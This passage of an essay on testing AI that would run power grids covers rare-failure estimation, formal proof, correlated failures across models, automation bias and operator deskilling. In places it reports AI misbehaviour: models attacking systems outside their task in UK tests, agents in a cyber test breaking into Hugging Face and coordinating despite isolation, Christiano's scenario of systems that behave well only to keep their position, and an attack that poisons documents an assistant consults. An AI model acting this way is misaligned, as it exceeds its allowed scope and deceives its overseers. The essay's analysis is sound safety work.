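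He added that military software usually becomes reliable only after people have used it and repaired it. Programmers travelled by helicopter to Navy ships to fix bugs, and left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A nuclear war would be over before programmers could make such repairs.

Parnas arguably set too high a standard for intercepting missiles. He judged the shield against President Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which requires it to work almost perfectly the first time. A shield that stopped half the missiles could still save millions of lives, so it could be worth having even without extreme confidence in it. This argument is weaker for the shield's other task of giving warning, because a false alarm could help to start a war.

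Parnas also doubted that AI would help. The AI he had in mind mostly followed rules copied from human experts, and systems that learn from data have since overtaken it. But he also asked whether any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. That question still matters because a modern model would need to learn from examples of the enemy's decoys, which the enemy has good reason to hide.

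A grid is easier to test because it runs every day, so an AI in the control room would soon build up a long record of normal operation. But the company most needs to know how the AI would behave in a collapse like Spain's, which no operator would cause deliberately as a test. For such emergencies, the company faces much the same testing problem as Parnas.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

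If failures are too rare to appear in a random sample, testers can look for them where they are most likely. In *importance sampling*, testers include dangerous situations more often than these normally occur, then correct for this when estimating the failure rate. For example, if sudden losses of a power plant are 1,000 times as common in the test as in real life, each failure during one counts as a thousandth of a failure. A test of one million cases can then measure failures during plant losses as precisely as a random test of one billion.

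Salako and Muhammad note that testers of self-driving cars already use methods of this kind. The correction depends on knowing how common each situation is. Testers can also over-sample only the dangers they have thought of, so a failure with an unexpected cause remains as rare in the test as before.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often language models produce outputs that are too rare to find by random sampling. Searching for inputs that lead to the output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal calculations, and both worked better than random sampling. But the experiment used small models and inputs from a precisely defined source, and nobody can precisely describe everything that might happen next in a control room.

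Jones and colleagues (2025) studied larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each request in a test, they estimated the chance that it would produce a harmful response. The highest of these chances grew in a regular way as they added requests, so they could predict behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

If a thousandfold gain held for the grid, a developer could use three billion test decisions to make a forecast about three trillion. The forecast would still depend on the pattern continuing beyond the range anyone has checked, and on real requests having the same mix as the test requests. These methods are most useful for showing that an AI is worse than its vendor claims, because a high estimate is a good reason to refuse the AI, while a low one may only mean that the testers looked in the wrong places.

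### Proof in place of testing

A mathematical proof could cover situations that nobody has tested. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directs at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Engineers write a mathematical model of a particular grid and a list of safety limits, such as a minimum amount of backup power. A powerful AI uses these to produce a narrow AI to control that grid and a proof that the controller will respect the limits in every situation the model allows.

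A separate program checks the proof before anyone uses the controller. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the company doesn't have to trust the powerful AI that wrote it. Once the controller is running, operators monitor whether the real grid still behaves like the model.

In June 2025, Dalrymple wrote that the programme's approach still needed significant work before anyone could use it in critical infrastructure. Researchers were still developing the mathematical languages they needed, and ARIA was preparing to fund teams to work out what the production facility would look like.

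Proofs about software have advanced since Parnas dismissed them in 1985, when he had seen none for a program of even 500 lines. By 2009, Klein and colleagues had proved in *seL4* that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, matched its specification. Proving that a large AI model behaves correctly is much harder because the model consists of billions of learned numbers and nobody has a complete specification of what it should do. This is a good reason for Safeguarded AI to aim for narrow controllers.

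A proof applies to the mathematical model, so a mistake in the model can make a correct proof useless. Dalrymple gives as an example a safety requirement that voltage never drop below a certain level. The Spanish grid collapse began when voltage rose too high. A controller proven to respect only the lower limit could have met that requirement until the plants started disconnecting. Engineers would surely include an upper limit too, but they would also have to think of every other danger.

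The causes of a real accident can also take a long time to understand. When Dalrymple wrote, a few weeks after the Spanish blackout, experts suspected it was caused by changes in renewable output and problems with keeping the grid synchronised. A model based on that explanation might have left out how power plants responded to high voltage, which turned out to be crucial.

Engineers have long allowed for imperfect models by adding a safety margin, such as making a bridge stronger than their calculations require. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software often has no equivalent, because a tiny change in its input can completely change its output. A grid controller is a partial exception, since voltage and frequency are physical quantities that engineers can keep well inside their limits. But a margin does not protect against an event that the model leaves out, such as an attacker feeding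 the controller false readings.

Proof is most promising for simple claims about small programs. For example, it may be easier to prove that a separate limiter will block any instruction to disconnect more than a set number of customers than to prove that a large AI will never give one. The proof would support one part of the safety argument, but the AI's own failure rate would remain unknown.

### When the safety argument is wrong

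Whether a claim rests on tests, simulations or proof, it comes with an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg show how much this matters when the claimed probability is tiny. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The vendor's figure is only P(X given A). Suppose it is one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and if it is wrong, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000:

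0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The probability of disaster is now about one in a million, 1,000 times the vendor's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so reducing the AI's failure probability to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

Assuming only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake in a vendor's safety case is quite generous to the vendor. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions in an earlier sample were for honest mistakes. Software errors can also survive years of use. Programmers took nine years to find one in a widely used Java search routine. A safety case might be checked more carefully than a medical paper, but the vendor has a financial interest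 in its conclusion.

If a failure probability is estimated at one in a billion, the true figure could be much higher but can be lower by at most one in a billion. A mistake is therefore far more likely to have made the estimate much too low than much too high, whereas a moderate estimate could be wrong in either direction. The correction matters much less for the current control room, because adding one in a million to a 2% yearly chance of a blackout barely changes it.

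Nobody can measure one of the formula's inputs, the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. Changing that number from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 would multiply the answer by 100. The formula shows that the vendor's figure is too low to rely on, but it can't give an accurate replacement.

Suppose a grid vendor claims that its AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each year. The company thinks there is a 1% chance that the vendor's argument is badly wrong, in which case the AI would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. The overall risk is then about 0.1% a year, the same as the baseline assumed for the team in the earlier calculations, even though the vendor's figure made the AI look 1,000 times safer.

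A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. A year of simulation and a mathematical proof are not independent if both use the same model of the grid, because one mistake in that model could undermine both.

The same problem arises in physics. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 when discussing the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small, even if its conclusion is correct. The physicist could reasonably say that known physics rules the disaster out, but the remaining risk depends on the chance that known physics is wrong.

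Some regulators refuse to accept very low failure probabilities for software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for British nuclear power stations that never assumes a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 each time safety-critical software is needed. If a plant needs greater reliability, it has to get the rest from separate equipment. Guidance for aircraft software sets no numerical target, on the grounds that no available method could produce a trustworthy failure probability. Instead, it specifies how companies should develop and check the code.

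The British aviation authority certified the A320, which depends heavily on software, although one of its senior officials, quoted in *Design for Validation*, admitted that there were limits to what the authority could verify. The aircraft's long service shows that a system can be worth using even if nobody could prove its reliability beforehand. This precedent is weaker for a large AI model because nobody can read the model's rules.

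### How reliable are current agents?

The claims discussed so far are of one failure in a million or a billion, but published tests of general-purpose agents deal with much higher failure rates. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives agents software tasks and compares the results with the time skilled people need for the same work. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes in four out of five.

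METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest its tasks can measure. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months.

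That is very fast progress on task length, but at the 80% horizon the agent still fails one time in five, which is 200,000 times as often as one in a million. METR's tests were never meant to measure such rare failures. Extending the smooth curve METR fits to its results for Claude Opus 4.5 to one failure in a million would give tasks that take a person about a millionth of a second, which is a meaningless figure.

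The comparison is also unfair to the agents, because METR picks tasks hard enough to find out where agents start to fail, and an agent that fails to finish a program has usually harmed nobody. Balancing a grid involves many short, similar decisions, which an agent might make far more reliably. Before relying on this, a grid company would need to test the agent on the company's own work and count only harmful mistakes.

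Some failures, such as attacking systems outside the assigned task, are more worrying than unfinished work. The Next Web (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that two recent OpenAI models did this in about 6% and 29% of runs in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, with the developer's cyber safeguards switched off. Those rates come from cyber tests and can't be applied directly to a control room, but they are far too high to call small.

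The failure rate of narrow AI is easier to measure. Suppose a company tests a demand-forecasting model on ten years of hourly records that it did not use in training, and finds no dangerously wrong forecasts. If the hours were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 29,000 forecasts. Hours on the same day are not independent, so counting days is safer and gives a bound of about 1 in 1,200 days. The company can check this claim before it relies on the model. If a dangerous forecast every three or four years is too many, it can keep enough power plants ready to cover the error.

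## What changes when many AI systems can fail together?

The calculations so far have mostly dealt with one AI running one grid. If that AI does well, neighbouring companies will probably buy it too, and the damage will then depend partly on whether the copies fail at the same time.

Suppose ten regional grids each have a 1% chance of failing in a given storm. The average number of failures per storm is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, whether or not the failures are linked. If the grids fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same storm is 0.01^10, or 10^−20, which is small enough to ignore. But if all ten run the same AI, and a storm triggers a flaw in either every copy or none, the chance that all ten fail is 1%.

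Losing ten grids is probably more than ten times as bad as losing one, because failed grids cannot send each other power or repair crews. One simple way to represent this is to let the damage grow with the square of the number of grids lost, so that one failure does 1 unit of damage and ten do 100. For independent grids, the expected damage is the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its average:

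10 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.1² = 0.109

For grids that fail together, the figure is 0.01 × 100 = 1, about nine times as much. A company that tested the AI only on its own grid would see no difference, because that grid's chance of failure is 1% in both cases.

The calculation assumes that damage rises with the square of the number of grids lost. If damage rose in proportion to that number instead, the expected damage would be the same whether the grids failed together or independently. A storm is also less likely to bring down at least one grid when they fail together (1%, compared with 9.6% for independent grids). A country that could cope with ten failed grids about as easily as with one would therefore be better off if they failed together, but it is hard to think of such a country.

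### The beta factor

Real systems fall between these extremes. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several systems from one shared cause, such as the same AI model, update or input. The *beta factor* (β), which the nuclear-safety engineer Karl Fleming introduced in 1975, is the share of a system's failures that have a common cause. In the simplest beta-factor model, a shared cause brings down every system at once. A grid with failure probability *p* then has a β*p* chance of failing along with all the others and about a (1 − β)*p* chance of failing from a cause that affects it alone.

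For the ten grids, the model gives these results.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that at least one grid fails | Chance that all ten fail | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 10^−20 | 0.109 |
| 1% | 9.5% | 0.01% | 0.118 |
| 10% | 8.7% | 0.1% | 0.197 |
| 50% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.552 |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 1 |

Even if common causes account for only 1% of each grid's failures (a beta factor of 1%), the chance of losing every grid is 1 in 10,000. If the share is 10%, common causes account for about half of the expected damage.

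For well-separated hardware, engineers commonly use values between about 1% and 10%. They base these on past failures and checklists of factors such as whether two devices share a power supply or a maintenance crew. Nobody has comparable records for AI systems that run grids. Even identical copies of a model would not always fail together, because each copy would receive different inputs from its grid.

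The model also treats every common cause as affecting all the systems, while many real ones affect only some. *Correlated failure* is the broader term for any failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

### Programs written separately

Buying from different suppliers should lower the beta factor, but how much depends on how far their products actually differ. N-version programming, which takes a majority vote among separately written programs, relies on those programs failing independently. Butler and Finelli showed that testing could not confirm that independence, and an earlier experiment had already given good reason to doubt it.

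In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Once the programs had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of those inputs, and eight programs failed on two of them, far more overlap than chance could explain. The students had not discussed their work with each other, but many had trouble with the same geometry.

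In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used the original specification with five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so changing the model or the language did not remove the cause.

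Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times per million inputs on average, and a group of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three did not fail at all. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once per million:

3 × (387/1,000,000)² ≈ 0.45 per million

A company that assumed the failures were independent would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of almost 300. A beta factor of one-third would produce a similar result.

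Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was less than 30% of that expected under independence. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request. These were contest problems with exact specifications, so ambiguity should have contributed less than it did in the interceptor experiment, where it was a major cause of shared failures.

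### Shared mistakes among language models

A general-purpose agent on a balancing desk would make decisions itself instead of writing a program to make them, so the errors models share when answering questions are closer to the grid company's problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

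These percentages show that when an operator checks one model's advice against another's, agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models may have made the same mistake. The percentages are not beta factors, because they leave out how often both models are wrong.

Models from the same company had more errors in common. But a Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A grid company that bought both models would have gained almost no protection from using two suppliers.

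More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. So better models may fail less often but share a larger proportion of their remaining failures.

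Both of those studies used models that are now old and tests with a fixed set of answers. A more recent one, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), asked models to judge which of two responses was better. It measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's own Gemini models. When *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, their combined verdict is worth roughly as much as that of this many independent judges:

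*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Six leading models with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help much, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would equal only 2.3 independent ones.

The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07. So useful diversity exists, but a company may have to use a less accurate model to get it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

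A regulator that measured only the correlation between pairs of systems could miss the risk that all of them fail together. Suppose three controllers each fail in half of all severe storms, and any two fail together in a quarter of those storms, as independent controllers would. If all three were fully independent, they would all fail together in one storm in eight. But the same figures are consistent with any rate from zero to one in four.

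Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of them. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that this would happen on only 2.3% of the problems. The size of the gap is uncertain because 5.2% is just 17 problems, and any mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of all 67 models.

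Nobody has run such a comparison on the decisions of a grid's balancing desk. Narrow AI systems may share fewer errors than language models do, because each company can train its system on its own grid's records. But the systems can still share inputs. If ten companies' demand forecasts all rely on the same weather forecast and a storm arrives six hours earlier than predicted, all ten will be wrong, however different their models are.

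### One update and one router

A recent accident, not caused by AI, shows how a small shared fault can spread. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its software on Windows computers around the world. According to the company's analysis, the update referred to 21 pieces of data but the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed the computer. Earlier updates of the same type had worked because none needed the 21st piece.

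CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres lost the use of computers on the same morning. The crashed computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's main customers included large organisations that do important work. Computers running other operating systems kept working.

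If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of its customers' machines first and waited a few hours, the same mistake would have crashed tens of thousands of computers instead of millions. The company has since begun releasing updates in stages. Delaying a security update is risky, because it may protect customers from an attack already under way. Updates to an AI that balances a grid would rarely be that urgent, so a developer could install each one on a single grid and monitor it for weeks before updating the next.

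On 13 November 2026, the FAA halted departures across the United States because of a problem that began with one router. At a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, a technician from the contractor L3Harris was connecting new equipment to a fibre-optic line that had an undetected fault. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports the agency chief's testimony that the technician forced the change through. This set off a flood of signals that spread from a backup copper line across the network.

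The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Older equipment became unstable, disrupting 17 of the 22 centres that control traffic between airports. According to Travel Noire (2026), the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers and contributed to over 18,000 cancelled flights in three days. NDTV Profit's *One Router, Over 9,000 Canceled Flights* (2026) reports that officials found no evidence that AI was involved.

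L3Harris blames the ground stop on an incompatibility between two types of router. The company had made similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control, and 68 routers of the same model were already running, according to WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026). That record made the work in Arkansas look routine, but it could not reveal a weakness that appeared only when new equipment was used with a faulty line. All the centres shared the network that had this weakness.

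About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began. They landed safely, partly because some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked. Air traffic control also has a fairly safe fallback, which is to keep aircraft on the ground until the problem is over. Power grid operators don't have a similar option, because customers would still need electricity if the same kind of fault stopped the balancing of 17 out of 22 regional grids.

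### When too many companies use AI

A grid can also perform worse as AI spreads, even if no two systems share a flaw. This happened in the simulation by Tapia and colleagues, where performance fell once many companies had an AI that gave them more options.

Each player either generates power or buys it for customers. Players act in their own interest, but all of them lose if supply and demand don't match. At each step, the program randomly picks one player to revise its choice. It also randomly cuts some players off from the communications network, and those players repeat their last choice. Players usually pick the option with the best payoff but occasionally pick a poor one.

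In the version that went wrong, players with AI could consider every possible option, while those without it could consider only options close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve players of each type. They also gave it to six players of only one type. They ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

With one AI user of each type, the grid improved slowly. With three, it quickly reached its best state and stayed fairly stable. With more, it still improved quickly, but a growing number of runs later slid into a much worse state and tended to stay there.

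A player that can choose any move can occasionally make a very large mistake, such as cutting its output far too much. The next player may be unable to correct this because it is a buyer when the grid needs a generator, has reached its own limit, or makes a mistake too. Players without AI can move only a little at a time, so their mistakes are small and others can easily correct them.

Tapia and colleagues also tested the obvious remedy this suggests. They restricted the players with AI to options near their current choice, like everyone else, but let them keep the other advantages of AI. The grid then settled into a stable state. The total loss was about a fifth of that in the bad state, but about 60 times that in the best settings with only a few AI users. Limits on what an AI may do could therefore protect a grid, but still leave considerable losses. A looser limit might do better, but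 the researchers didn't look for the best one.

This result has several limitations. It comes from one algorithm, which Tapia and colleagues took from an earlier grid model, and they could not fully reproduce the algorithm's published results. In their reproduction, where every player had every option, some runs also ended up in the bad state. The problem therefore seems to come from giving many players a lot of freedom, and would arise in the model with or without AI. The model has no power lines that can overload, so it cannot show a blackout spreading. RAND published the work as a working paper, without formal peer review.

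Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it would be hard to detect in a trial. The first few companies to adopt the AI would accurately report good results, but those results would depend partly on neighbours that had not yet adopted it.

### How a crisis could spread

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a more extreme danger in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In his scenario, people have handed much of the world's work to AI systems that developers trained by rewarding good results. Some of those systems may have come to seek influence for its own sake. Such a system behaves well because that is the best way to keep its position, so its record looks the same as that of a system with no such aim.

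Small failures occur along the way, and people fix the ones they see. This removes the systems that misbehave early but does little about those that behave well only as long as doing so benefits them. Meanwhile, society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. Then a shock, such as a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster, causes a few systems to fail. Their failure makes conditions less familiar for the rest, and more of them fail. Any system that was behaving well only to keep its position now has less reason to do so. Christiano calls the result a *correlated automation failure*.

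The argument's claim about AI motives is much more speculative than its claim about society's dependence on AI. Nobody has shown that an AI running infrastructure was secretly seeking influence, and developers may learn to detect such aims before society becomes that dependent. Different systems might also have different goals and interfere with each other.

A large shock can also cause the cascade without any bad motives, by pushing many ordinary AIs outside the conditions of their training at the same moment. A beta factor measured in calm years is therefore a poor guide to a crisis. On an ordinary day, ten grids have different small problems, so their AIs will mostly make different mistakes. During a continental cold spell or a coordinated cyberattack, they all face the same unfamiliar problem, just when each grid most needs help from the others.

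AI systems can also fail together because they communicate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that many of the agents had worked together, although they were supposed to be isolated. This suggests we shouldn't assume that separate copies of an agent will act separately, although a cybersecurity test is very different from a control room, and the incident is not evidence that the agents had the motives Christiano describes. Grid companies constantly exchange data and instructions, so their agents would have legitimate channels for influencing each other.

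### What a second supplier is worth

The most direct defence is for neighbouring grids to buy from different suppliers. Suppose five of the ten grids use one AI and five use another, and a flaw in either AI brings down all five of its grids. If damage still rises with the square of the number of grids that fail, the expected damage depends on how reliable the second AI is and how many failures the two AIs share.

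| Arrangement | Chance that all ten grids fail | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| One AI with a 1% failure probability | 1% | 1 |
| Two AIs, each 1%, failing independently | 0.01% | 0.51 |
| Two AIs, each 1%, with a third of failures shared | 0.34% | 0.67 |
| Two AIs, one 1% and one 3%, failing independently | 0.03% | 1.02 |

A second AI that is just as good and fails independently halves the expected damage. If the two share a third of their failures, as the interceptor programs roughly did, the reduction is only a third. If the second AI fails three times as often as the first, the expected damage is no lower than with one supplier, although the chance of losing all ten grids is still far lower. Whether to accept a worse AI for the sake of diversity therefore depends on how much worse ten blackouts are than five.

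The fact that two AI systems come from different vendors is weak evidence that the systems themselves differ. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to developers training on overlapping public data, building on common base models and checking their work with the same tests. Two grid vendors, for example, might have built their products on the same large model. Companies using both products would therefore have to measure how often they fail on the same inputs, and measure it again whenever either vendor updates its model.

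Using different AIs has other drawbacks. Each additional AI needs its own contracts, trained staff and safety checks. Operators also gather less evidence about each AI. Ten grids running the same AI build up ten years of experience with it every year, but if they are split evenly between AIs from two suppliers, each AI gets only five. By the rule of three, the upper bound on each AI's failure probability would then be twice as high after the same period without a failure. A repair that fixes one AI may also be useless for the other.

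Mixing products can also cause failures. If L3Harris is right about the cause of the ground stop, each type of router might have worked well in a network with no other type. Neighbouring grids constantly react to each other, so two AIs that work well alone could have similar trouble together. If frequency fell, both might raise output at the same time and then cut back too far. The companies would have to test every pair of AIs running neighbouring grids, as well as each AI alone.

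Some forms of diversity are cheaper. Grids that use the same AI can stagger their updates so that they never all change on the same day. This would protect them against a faulty update like CrowdStrike's, but not against an old flaw that a storm triggers everywhere at once. Running some grids on conventional software with fixed rules would help with that, because such software is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model.

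A single power company has little reason to pay for a different AI from the one its neighbours use. If nine neighbours already use the best AI on the market, the tenth lowers its own chance of failure by buying it too. A different AI would make the tenth company more likely to have power when its neighbours did not, but most of the benefit would go to the neighbours. All ten could therefore end up with the same AI even though each made a sensible choice for itself. Only somebody responsible for the whole region, such as a regulator, would have a strong reason to limit how many of its grids one model may run.

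## How far do human supervisors and backup systems reduce the risk?

Using different AIs makes it less likely that many grids will fail together. Within one grid, the company depends on its fallback to stop an AI failure from turning into a blackout. Harm then requires both to fail:

P(harm) = P(AI fails) × P(fallback fails, given that the AI has failed)

Suppose the AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously each year. An independent fallback that fails 1 time in 100 cuts the chance of harm to 1 in 100,000 a year. If the fallback is a team of operators who are out of practice and fail half the time, the chance of harm is 1 in 2,000 a year, 50 times higher.

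A fallback's *conditional failure rate* is how often the fallback fails when the AI has failed. It matters as much as the AI's own reliability, and improving the AI can raise this rate. Suppose a new AI fails ten times less often, but the operators then get so little practice that their conditional failure rate rises from 1% to 50%. The chance of harm increases fivefold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000.

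Shared causes also make operators more likely to fail when the AI does. If one in ten AI failures comes from something that also disables the operators, such as a communications fault that freezes their screens, the operators will fail in about 11% of AI failures even if they handle 99% of the remaining cases. The chance of harm is then about 1 in 9,200 a year.

A company can't measure this rate by testing operators on ordinary problems. An AI is most likely to fail in conditions unlike those it was trained on, so people will often have to take over in the most confusing situations.

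### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

People sometimes catch a computer's error, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a warning of American missiles to be false. But automation makes this harder. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

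Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If a power plant slowly loses output, an AI might make up the difference from batteries and hold frequency at 60 Hz. The operator would see nothing unusual until the batteries ran out.

Even an operator who looks closely may follow automated advice when it is wrong, a tendency called *automation bias*. Most of the recent experiments on it come from medicine, where researchers can compare a decision with the correct diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports an experiment in which inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the AI's advice was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the advice was wrong.

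Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors to answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Average accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But in 48 cases the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of those (35%) the doctor abandoned the correct answer. In a control room, operators would often see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view.

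Doctors rejected the AI's wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the wrong answers with convincing sources may have been harder to spot. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on cited documents as a safeguard, as CAISO's outage tool partly does. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how an attacker could exploit trust in such documents in a power grid. The attacker alters a document that an AI assistant consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a hurried operator accepts it because it appears to follow procedure.

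Asking people whether they trust an AI is a poor way to predict whether they will follow its advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. In contrast, 223 dermatologists in an earlier study by Küper and colleagues mostly relied on their own judgement rather than on AI. Because automation bias varies, a grid company can't take a figure from medicine and put it into the formula. It would have to measure how often its own operators reject bad advice, for instance by inserting wrong recommendations into simulator exercises.

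People can even keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. An earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute found this effect. In the later study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples first with an AI that gave wrong advice about one type, and then without it. Warning them that the AI could be wrong reduced the effect. This gives a grid company another reason to doubt that its fallback is independent, since operators who learned the job from an AI might repeat its errors when they replace it.

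### How much time is there to intervene?

Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from a machine has no such preparation and must act on very little information.

Some problems on the Texas desk develop slowly enough for a person to step in. The operator's procedure for low frequency runs over 25 minutes, so a person could notice that an AI had failed to call on more plants and call on them instead. But nobody can check 900 control signals an hour one by one, and the Spanish grid collapsed in under half a minute. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She argued that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

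Even a few minutes may not be enough for people to take over safely when automation fails. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the confused crew stalled it. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Airliners became much safer over the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits, so the crash doesn't show that automation made flying more dangerous overall.

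Time pressure can also make each mistake worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate was about the same under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth. The 560 assessments include some in which the AI was right, so the experts must have given in to more than 7% of the wrong advice.

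### Do people lose the skill to take over?

Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of 1983 relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have the same skills. An out-of-practice operator tends to overcorrect and then can't tell whether the swings that follow come from the fault or from their own actions. She noted that operators need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

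The best-known recent evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were still using AI for other patients in the later period, although people sometimes describe the drop as the effect of taking it away.

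Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the two groups of patients a major concern and notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking for growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season or an existing trend could explain the change.

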